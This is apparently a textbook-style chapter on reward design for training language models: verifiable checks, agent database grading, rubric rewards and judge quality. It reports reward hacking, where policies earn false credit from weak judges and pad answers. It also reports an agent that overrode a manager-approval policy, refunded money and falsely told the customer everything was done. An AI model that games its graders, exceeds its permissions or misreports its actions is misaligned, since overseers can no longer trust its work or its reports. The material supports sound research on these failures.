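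A *false reject* happens when the check rejects a correct answer. If the reference is 3/4 and the policy writes 75%, a character-by-character comparison gives a reward of 0. Stripping the percent sign does not help, because 75 is not 0.75. The developer can add a rule that turns percentages into fractions, but another question may ask "What percentage of the class passed?" and have 75 as its reference. The new rule then turns a correct "75%" into 0.75, and the check rejects it. A bad extraction rule can cause every answer to be rejected, which is why Verma lists the extractor among the first things to inspect when the reward stays at zero.

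### Running tests and checking proofs

To score a program, the verifier runs it on prepared inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. If test $j$ has input $I_j$ and expected output $O_j$, the usual reward is

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y(I_j)=O_j \text{ for every test } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $y(I_j)$ is what the policy's program returns for that input. The verifier runs the code in an isolated environment with a time limit, so that an endless loop or a harmful command affects nothing else.

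The lecture's example is a function, fib(n), that should return the nth Fibonacci number. The only test checks that fib(10) equals 55, so a function that returns 55 for every n earns the full reward. An honest attempt that uses a formula with square roots also earns it, even though rounding makes its values wrong for large n. Each case is a *false accept*, meaning that the check passes a wrong answer. A second test, that fib(11) equals 89, would catch the first function but not the second.

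Database queries have the same problem. A common check runs the policy's query and the reference query on the same database and compares the results. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* that two queries can return the same results without being equivalent. If someone asks for customers with more than ten orders, a query for customers with *at least* ten is wrong, but it still returns the right list if no customer in the test database has exactly ten.

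Formal proofs leave much less room for false accepts. The policy writes its proof in a language such as Lean, in which every statement has an exact meaning, and a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The reward is 1 if the proof reaches the stated theorem without a gap. The reward program must also reject placeholders such as Lean's "sorry" keyword, which lets an author skip a step and produces only a warning. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) counts proof checkers among the few verifiers that are effectively sound and complete, meaning that they accept every valid proof and no invalid ones.

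A proof checker's guarantee applies only to the formal statement. Someone has to translate the problem from ordinary language, and the translation can be wrong. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative values. A careless translation of a problem about differences can therefore produce an easier theorem, and the checker will accept a valid proof of it.

### Checking instructions, and the origin of RLVR

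A program can also check some instructions about form. If the prompt asks for at most 100 words in three bullet points, including the word "refund", the program counts the words, counts the lines that start with a bullet and searches for the keyword. The developer has to decide details such as whether "well-known" is one word or two. A larger limitation is that three short bullet points of nonsense also pass if one of them contains "refund".

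Tülu 3, the 2024 model whose developers coined the term RLVR, learned from checks on whether its mathematical answers were correct and whether it followed formatting instructions. The mathematical problems came from GSM8K and a similar set, MATH. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that reference answers in these sets average fewer than two words, which makes them easy to match. According to Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) in *VERIF*, simple code can check all the instructions.

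The developers first trained the model to imitate good answers, then used DPO on about 271,000 preference pairs, and finally trained it with verifiable rewards. Peng and colleagues found that, between the end of the imitation stage and the end of all training, the model's GSM8K score rose from 78.8 to 88.4 per cent. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, rose from 68.4 to 79.7. These gains include the effect of DPO, so they do not measure how much the verifiable rewards contributed. Peng and colleagues call the effect of verifiable rewards on instruction following limited. Verifiable rewards became much more prominent with reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, although Lambert notes that such models still use a great deal of RLHF.

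### Inspecting what an agent changed

Some tasks require changing a record instead of giving an answer. An *agent* is a language model that acts by calling software tools, for instance to change a hotel booking or issue a refund. Its closing message is weak evidence of success, because the agent can confirm a change to a customer without having saved it. Microsoft built a test system called ThinkingBox to catch this. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes ThinkingBox as grading agents on "the records they leave behind, not the sentences they generate".

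Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who wants a quiet room. At the start, the database holds a booking with no special requests and an open support ticket. Another language model plays the traveller and supplies details such as the booking reference only when the agent asks. The agent looks up and changes records through its tools. When the conversation ends, the verifier computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the resulting database and compares it with the hash of the expected one. In the expected database, the booking carries the request for a quiet room away from lifts and ice machines, and the ticket is marked solved. Any missing, wrong or extra change produces a different hash. Finally, a judge decides whether the agent told the traveller that the request depends on availability.

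Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the database, so earlier attempts cannot affect later ones. A server crash could still look like a failure by the agent, so Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, which covers training with ThinkingBox, reports infrastructure failures separately.

Microsoft also shows how a different check could produce false rejects. A test might require the agent to fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, change the booking and update the ticket, in that order. An agent that reads the ticket first, or skips a profile it does not need, would fail despite doing the job. Comparing databases instead allows any sequence of steps that produces the right result. But because the comparison uses a hash, an agent could fail just for typing a comma after "Quiet room", unless the software tidies free text first.

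The benchmark has 507 tasks set in five fictional businesses, including a retailer and a car insurer. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Success Isn't Reliability* that the verdict on 477 of these tasks depends only on the database. An agent that makes the right change but describes it wrongly to the customer still passes. That pass is a false accept if the agent's job includes reporting the change accurately.

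Li and colleagues also used the verdict as a reward. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on 187 non-benchmark tasks that it solved on some attempts and failed on others. In each of 50 training steps, the model attempted 18 tasks eight times each. The reward was 1 if every check passed and 0 otherwise. The model's average success rate on the benchmark rose from 51.70 to 60.78 per cent. OpenAI's much more capable GPT-6 Astra scored 58.31 per cent, but it had not been trained on tasks of this kind.

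In one task from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller asks to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. Before training, the model made the switch without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It also refunded money and told the traveller that everything was done. After training, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts. The number of benchmark tasks it passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 before training to 107 afterwards.

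The starting figure is uncertain, because Li and colleagues report that the untrained model passed all 20 attempts on 10.93 per cent of tasks, or about 55 tasks instead of 38. The improvement is large by either count. But according to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Microsoft's training results, the number of tasks that the model solved at least once in 20 attempts fell slightly, from 453 to 446. Training made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve, without increasing the number it could solve. PyTorchKR adds that the 187 training tasks are not public, and that the project's documentation describes the benchmark as new tasks in the same kinds of workflow. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the model would do in an unfamiliar business.

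### Learning only from failures

A program that fails a sound test is certainly wrong, but one that passes every test may still have a fault. Xu and colleagues call this *one-sided verifiability*. They measured it on answers from Qwen3-4B, before any further training, by comparing the results of checks that are easy to run with whether each answer was correct. For programming tasks, the check was the public tests that come with each problem. For logic puzzles, a program checked the format and whether each value was allowed, without solving the puzzle. For olympiad problems, a language model looked for mistakes in the solution.

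| Task set | Check | Accepted answers that were wrong (%) | Wrong answers that the check caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public tests | 24.0 | 89.2 |
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 20.7 | 91.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and allowed values | 73.0 | 34.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics and physics) | Search for mistakes by a language model | 46.3 | 12.5 |

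The tests for TACO and CodeContests catch similar shares of wrong programs, yet a passing program is three times as likely to be wrong on TACO because the policy writes correct programs less often there. The figures imply that about 62 of every 1,000 TACO programs are correct. About 114 of the 938 wrong ones also pass, so most passing programs are wrong. On CodeContests, about 250 of every 1,000 programs are correct, and only about 65 wrong ones pass. A test suite that works well for a strong policy can therefore give a very unreliable reward for a weak one.

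Failures were much more reliable than passes. Tests and format checks by definition never reject a correct answer here, as long as the tests are right. Of the answers that the language model looking for mistakes rejected, 95.8 per cent were wrong.

Ordinary training makes every answer that passes more probable, including the false accepts. Xu and colleagues propose a method, negative-only policy optimisation (NOPO), that never does this directly. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the verifier sorts them into failures and passes. Training then lowers the probability of the failures by minimising this loss for each one:

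$$\ell(x,y)=\frac{2}{b}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{b}\right)$$

The fraction compares the failed answer's current probability with its probability under the reference policy, and $b$ is a positive constant. The downward push weakens as the fraction shrinks. With $b=1$, an answer that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability gets less than a fifth of the original push. Without this weakening, training would keep pushing down answers that are already rare.

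Lowering the probability of some answers must raise the probability of others, and a failure gives no information about which ones. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss by the share of the 16 answers that passed. If four passed, the twelve failures are penalized at a quarter of full strength. If none passed, the prompt has no effect on training, because the probability could move to answers that are just as bad. The number of passes still affects training, so false accepts can still do some harm.

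Xu and colleagues compared NOPO with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method that scores each answer against the others in its group and uses passes as well as failures. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests as pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers was correct.

| | 1 answer | 16 answers | 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
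| Before training | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

Averaged over five task sets, NOPO reached 52.9 per cent with 16 answers, against 48.9 for GRPO and 46.9 before training. The abstract emphasises such results, but NOPO hardly improved the first answer on CodeContests, where GRPO gained 12 points, and its accuracy with one answer fell slightly on LiveCodeBench. NOPO is useful when a later step can pick the correct answer from many, and a poor choice for a user who sees only one. It also needs a check that catches most failures. On OlympiadBench, where the language model found few of the mistakes, GRPO did slightly better than NOPO with the larger Qwen3-8B.

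### Trained verifiers for short answers

Many questions have a definite answer that no simple rule can match. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3 per cent of the mathematical questions they took from real exams had a single number as the answer. A rule suited 45.4 per cent of questions across many college subjects, such as medicine and law. The reference answers in their school mathematics collection averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on the level.

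Su and colleagues, like Yin and colleagues, use a language model as the verifier for such questions. Their verifier takes the question, an expert's reference answer and the last line of the policy's response, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. The reward can be this output or the probability the model assigns to "1", which preserves some of its uncertainty. Judging an answer is much easier with a reference than without one. Two large models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o, agreed closely on which answers matched, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

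Running a verifier with 72 billion parameters on every training answer takes a lot of compute, so the team trained a smaller one. They ran reinforcement learning with the large model as verifier and kept the 160,000 answers it judged. They then trained a model with seven billion parameters to imitate those judgements. Because the answers came from a policy still in training, they included the odd formatting that a verifier has to handle in practice.

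Even a crude rule greatly improved the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 43.4 per cent on the mathematics questions and 15.0 on the college subjects. Rewarding it whenever its response contained the reference text raised these scores to 57.2 and 24.2. A graded rule, which measured the word overlap between the response and the reference, left the mathematics score at 41.7, below where it started. Using the 72-billion-parameter verifier raised the mathematics score to 62.7, compared with 58.8 for a seven-billion-parameter verifier without special training. Su and colleagues trained a small verifier because of that gap, and they report accuracy gains of up to 8.0 per cent from their approach as a whole.

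Replacing a rule with a model reduces false rejects but introduces other errors. The small verifier learns the large one's mistakes along with its correct judgements. Both verifiers are given only the last line, so a lucky guess after faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound solution, as it does with most rules. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both supplied the training judgements and graded the final tests, so if it wrongly accepts some kind of answer, the policy can learn to give that kind of answer and its test score will rise. The agreement with GPT-4o makes this less worrying, but two language models can share a mistake, and their agreement doesn't show that human graders would agree.

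### Combining code and model checks

Instructions often mix requirements that code can check, such as a length of under 100 words, with ones that need judgment, such as the style of a friendly letter. Peng and colleagues call the first kind *hard* and the second *soft*. Their method, VerIF, uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check everything else. Each checker gives a score of 1 only if the answer meets all the requirements it checks. The reward is the average of the two scores, so a reply of the right length in the wrong style earns 0.5.

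Before training with VerIF, the team tested the division of labour by having the verifier pick which of two responses followed the instruction better.

| Verifier | Pairs that differ on hard requirements (%) | Pairs that differ on soft requirements (%) | All pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

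Many of the scores are below 50 per cent, presumably because a verifier that gives both responses the same score picks neither response. The language model did especially badly on length and keywords, which Peng and colleagues link to its difficulty with counting. Code can hardly assess style. The combination did clearly better than either part alone, but it still failed to identify the better response in about four out of ten pairs.

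This imperfect reward was good enough to train on. Peng and colleagues built a set of 22,000 instructions averaging 6.2 requirements each. Another language model wrote the code to check the hard requirements, and a manual check found almost no errors in it. They then trained the version of Tülu 3 that had learned only by imitation. Its IFEval score rose from 68.4 to 84.5 per cent, above the finished Tülu 3's 79.7. It also improved on instructions spread over several turns of conversation, although the training data had only single turns. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge compares whole responses, and its preference depends only partly on how precisely they follow instructions. The model's score there rose from 7.9 to 22.0, well short of the finished model's 39.9.

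Training with only the code or only the language model gave notably worse results than training with both. Peng and colleagues also trained a smaller, seven-billion-parameter verifier on QwQ-32B's judgements of responses to about 130,000 instructions, and a policy trained with it performed about as well as one trained with QwQ-32B. Readers can still disagree about whether a letter sounds friendly, however narrowly the prompt asks the question. VerIF turns the model's opinion into a 0 or a 1 and averages it with the result of a word count, so the opinion and the fact can't be told apart in the final number.

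## Rewards from written criteria graded by a language model

The instructions used in VerIF include explicit requirements, but most requests do not. For example, someone who asks what to do about a parent's chest pain sets no word limit, and the question has no reference answer. A good reply may also take several paragraphs. Developers can still score the reply by writing a *rubric*, a list of criteria for that prompt, and having a judge model mark each criterion.

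### From criteria to a single number

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric produces one overall grade, while an analytic rubric produces separate grades for dimensions such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric has a yes-or-no question for each of many small points. Most rubric rewards start from atomic rubrics.

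Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge returns $c_j=1$ if the criterion describes the answer and 0 if it does not. A common reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0}w_j}$$

An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one earns 1.

Suppose a user writes that their 62-year-old father has had a tight chest and a sore left arm for half an hour. Answer A tells the user in two plain sentences to call an ambulance because this could be a heart attack. Answer B says in plain language that it could be a heart attack and lists breathlessness and sweating as other signs, but suggests lying down for an hour first.

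| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 5 | Yes | No |
| Says that this could be a heart attack | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions another symptom to watch for, such as breathlessness | 2 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the pain passes | −4 | No | Yes |

The positive points add up to 10. Answer A earns 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 points, for a reward of 0.8. Answer B earns 2 + 2 + 1 − 4 = 1 point, for a reward of 0.1.

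Whether an answer mentions breathlessness is a fact on which two careful readers will nearly always agree, while plain language is a matter of degree. Choosing the criteria and weights is entirely a judgement. If the rubric's author had given the last criterion a weight of −1, the dangerous answer would have earned 0.4. Answer A would earn another 0.2 for adding a symptom, although a frightened reader may be better off with two sentences.

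Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide the grading between a program and a judge, as VerIF does. Their tasks are questions about images. For a factual criterion, a language model extracts a value from the answer, such as the time on a clock, and a program compares it with the target. The extracting model is not given the target, so it cannot copy it. A judge scores each of the other criteria 0, 0.5 or 1. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets no reward, so answer B would get none.

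Yu and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions, once with their rubrics and once with a check of only the final answer. Training with the rubrics raised the model's average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points more than training with the final-answer check. Many of these benchmarks contain questions with short, known answers, so the result mainly shows that partial credit for details can help a model reach the right answer.

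### Training on medical rubrics

The best-known test of rubric rewards is HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote roughly 48,000 criteria, more work than most developers can afford.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write the rubrics instead. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, a model read a reference answer and listed criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

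The weights in these rubrics can be arbitrary. One rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 units, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer is to start with about 150. An answer earns 5 points for using the formula and loses only 1 for giving the full dose without mentioning the risk. In the experiments, the team replaced these point values with one weight per label, from 0.3 for optional criteria to 1.0 for essential ones, with pitfalls at 0.9.

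The team also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give the answer a single grade from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than adding up the weights. Compared with training on a judge's grade without a rubric, it gave relative improvements of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues compared physicians' rubrics with generated ones by training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others.

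| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| A judge's grade, with no further guidance | 23.9 |
| A judge's grade, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7 |
| A generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
| A generated rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Most of the improvement over unguided grading came from showing the judge a reference answer. Turning that reference into a rubric added four more points. The paper describes even its weakest rubric as significantly better than grading against a reference, but the difference in its table is 0.3 points. The weights mattered less than the chest-pain example might suggest. In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged.

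GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and in the main HealthBench comparison, which makes that comparison partly circular. The gain on GPQA-Diamond does not have this problem, because that benchmark's answers are scored against an answer key.

### How good the judge has to be

Better judges cost more, and training requires verdicts on many thousands of answers. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether the expense is worthwhile. They compared 52 language models with Claude Opus 4.6 as judges and selected 12 to use as judges during training. They trained Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters on tasks from HealthBench and from PRBench, which has legal and financial questions. They used three of the strongest models available, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as reference judges to measure each training judge's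 accuracy and to grade the trained models.

The table gives results for the eight-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench. F1 measures how well a judge's verdicts match those of the reference judges, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judges (F1) | Policy's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT oss 120B | 0.79 | 0.43 |
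| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| No training | – | 0.33 |

Grok 4.20 produced the best policy, although its rate of agreement with the reference judges was among the lower ones. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the reference judges equally often, yet one produced a strong policy and the other's policy collapsed. Agreement did help identify very poor judges. When LFM2 24B graded the smallest policy, the average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one.

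Grading 1,000 answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Across all the tasks, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average one point out of 100 below the best policy in each comparison, while grading cost 98.8 per cent less than with the reference judges. An even cheaper choice of judge saved 99.7 per cent, but the policies trained with it scored 2.7 points below the best on average. On HealthBench, they scored 6.2 points below the best and achieved less than half of the possible improvement.

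Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma 4 26B as the judge after seeing how the policies trained with it performed, so a developer with a new task could not count on choosing as well. They never trained a policy with a reference judge, so their results don't show how much an expensive judge would have helped. The agreement figures in the table come from only 40 conversations, and they did not repeat runs in a controlled way, so small differences between judges may be due to chance.

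Agreement, like a reward model's accuracy, counts harmless and harmful errors alike. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias, such as overrating long answers, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Noise largely averages out over many answers. Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work on programming in which random errors in up to 20 per cent of test verdicts lowered performance by only about one point. Bias is more harmful because the policy can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. However, a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount does no damage, since training compares answers to the same prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore ignores any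 constant gap between the training judge and a stronger one, and treats only a growing gap as a sign of exploitation.

### False credit under weak and strong judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how such a gap grows. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with two judges. The weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 per cent of both. Every 25 training steps, the team checked the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

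With the weak judge, the share of false credit rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3 per cent and then fell to 27.7, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 31.6.

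This is compatible with the results of Plesner and colleagues, who also found that very weak judges do harm. Their cheap judges were not all weak, since Gemma 4 31B costs under a dollar per 1,000 answers and had the highest agreement in the table. Plesner and colleagues did not test specifically for exploitation.

The false credit fell into three groups of similar size. In 36 per cent of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the other 29 per cent, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. For example, an answer that says "heart problems can be serious" might get credit for warning of a heart attack. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

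Much of the policy's weakness came from not knowing the criteria. On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the prompt included the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the policy's score above 0.38 without the rubric. The researchers used this difference to develop a warning sign that takes little compute. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed it. The panel's scores rose as this gap shrank and stopped improving when it stopped shrinking. The correlation between the two was at least 0.91 in every main run.

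### Criteria that nobody wrote down

A judge can mark every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer, because the rubric may leave something out. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing the starting model with the policy trained on medical questions with rewards from the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when it judged without them. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

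| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long. They made more claims, and more of those claims were false.

The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90 per cent of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9 per cent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy went from meeting 28 per cent of the criteria for including something to meeting 42 per cent, while its performance on the criteria for avoiding something fell slightly.

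A physician can list the facts that a good reply should include, but not every way in which a reply might mislead or bore its reader. Flaws that no criterion covers don't affect the score. In the chest-pain example, answer A could add ten paragraphs on the history of cardiology without losing a point, and it would gain two points if one of them mentioned breathlessness. People who compare whole answers can object to such padding even if they didn't foresee it.

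The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain the policy on rubrics with more penalties. On HealthBench, where penalties carry 22.5 per cent of the weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. This fits the explanation, but HealthBench also differs in other ways.

The judges without rubrics also had written standards. Their instructions listed five qualities and required them to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. The result therefore shows a conflict between criteria written for each prompt and general criteria. No human readers compared the two models, so it is uncertain how strongly patients or doctors would share the panel's preference. Medical experts did check how the panel marks individual criteria, and the panel agreed with them about as well as physicians agree with one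 another.

Researchers have begun to propose remedies. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the criteria vary during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training.

### Rewarding a reference text's probability

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, compute rewards without using criteria or judges. They start with questions that have good reference answers, such as mathematical proofs, that no simple program can check. Given a question $x$, the policy writes reasoning $c$. The reward increases with the probability that the policy would assign to the reference answer $a^*$ after that reasoning.

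The aim is to raise the reference's overall probability, averaged over all the reasoning that the policy might write. Training cannot easily maximise the logarithm of that average, so the method, called JEPO, maximises a quantity that can never exceed it:

$$\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x)=\log\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,c)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,c)\big]$$

Suppose the policy is equally likely to write either of two lines of reasoning, and the reference has probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. The left side is the log of the average probability, log 0.5, or −0.69. The right side is the average of log 0.8 and log 0.2, or −0.92. Tang and colleagues narrow this gap by sampling several lines of reasoning and averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. This also gave better results in practice.

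Each update has two parts. The first reinforces reasoning that made the reference more probable than the other samples did. The second is ordinary imitation, which makes the reference more probable after the policy's reasoning.

On competition mathematics, where algebra software can check the answers, JEPO did about as well on test questions as training with that check. On a harder collection, the software could not check at least 40 per cent of the answers. JEPO trained on all the answers, including these, and scored slightly higher than training with the software check when a language model helped with the grading. When the software did the grading, training with its check improved the policy faster. JEPO favours whichever form of an answer the reference uses, such as 1/2 or 0.5, while a verifier can accept both.

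For proofs, Tang and colleagues compared JEPO only with imitation. JEPO gave unseen reference proofs a higher probability, but they did not assess whether the proofs that the policy wrote were correct. Without its imitation part, JEPO stopped improving at a worse level. The reward is calculated exactly, but it measures closeness to one person's wording. That closeness is a rough guide to whether a proof is correct, but for advice or a story it would favour one author's taste over an equally good alternative.

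### Changing the criteria during training

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) introduce written criteria one at a time in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. When they trained models to write stories on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest, so with three criteria the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

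The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model. It compares the policy's eight answers in pairs, and an answer's reward on each criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. For example, an answer that wins five comparisons earns 5/7. The method assumes that a model can recognise a better story than it usually writes. Self-grading is risky, and in the study by Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B collapsed when it acted as its own judge.

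Three professional annotators preferred stories by the trained Qwen3-4B to stories by the starting model 70.5 per cent of the time. On FictionBench, a writing test with GPT-5.2 as the judge, the trained model won 73.9 per cent of comparisons with the starting model. A model trained on a fixed rubric with absolute scores won only 57.5 per cent. A fixed rubric with pairwise comparison reached 69.6 per cent, so pairwise comparison accounted for most of the difference.

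On HealthBench, the method raised the score by 14.6 per cent, compared with 8.3 for a fixed general rubric and 13.5 for rubrics specific to each prompt. Its 13 general criteria came from HealthBench's own rubrics, so they were unusually well suited to the test.

Pairwise comparison mattered much less for health advice than for fiction. Replacing it with absolute scores, while still adding criteria one by one, cut the win rate on FictionBench from 73.9 to 55.7 per cent, but reduced the HealthBench gain only from 14.6 to 13.4. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the criteria. A judge can decide whether a reply lists the side effects of a treatment largely without reference to other replies. There is no fixed scale for how clear a story's plot is, and a judge can more easily say which of two stories has the clearer plot than score one alone.

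## How the form of a score changes the training update

A verifier usually returns 0 or 1, a rubric returns a fraction, and a reward model can return any number. These forms affect training differently because an update depends on how an answer's score compares with those of other answers to the same prompt. An accurate score can therefore still be a poor training signal, for example if every answer the policy writes to a prompt gets the same score.

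### From eight scores to one update

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook, reduces a whole family of training methods to one rule. For an answer $y$ with advantage $A$, the parameters change by

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ makes the answer more probable. The update moves them in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The size of the advantage determines how far they move.

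The methods differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers to the prompt and $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training also makes the sensible steps in a wrong answer less probable.

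| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer result always gets more weight in the training update. A single success on a hard problem counts for much more than any one of seven successes on an easy problem.

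Only the relative positions of the scores matter, so adding 100 to every reward or multiplying every reward by ten changes nothing. If a reward model gives two answers 0.51 and the other six 0.50, the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58, even if the difference is only noise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, mentions a variant called Dr. GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. With that variant, the update in this example would be a hundred times smaller than with rewards of 1 and 0.

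### When all eight answers fail

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This happens often on hard problems. A policy that succeeds on 5 per cent of its attempts fails all eight 66 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds on 1 per cent does so 92 per cent of the time. Some training methods discard such groups, which saves compute but does not help the policy with the problems it cannot solve.

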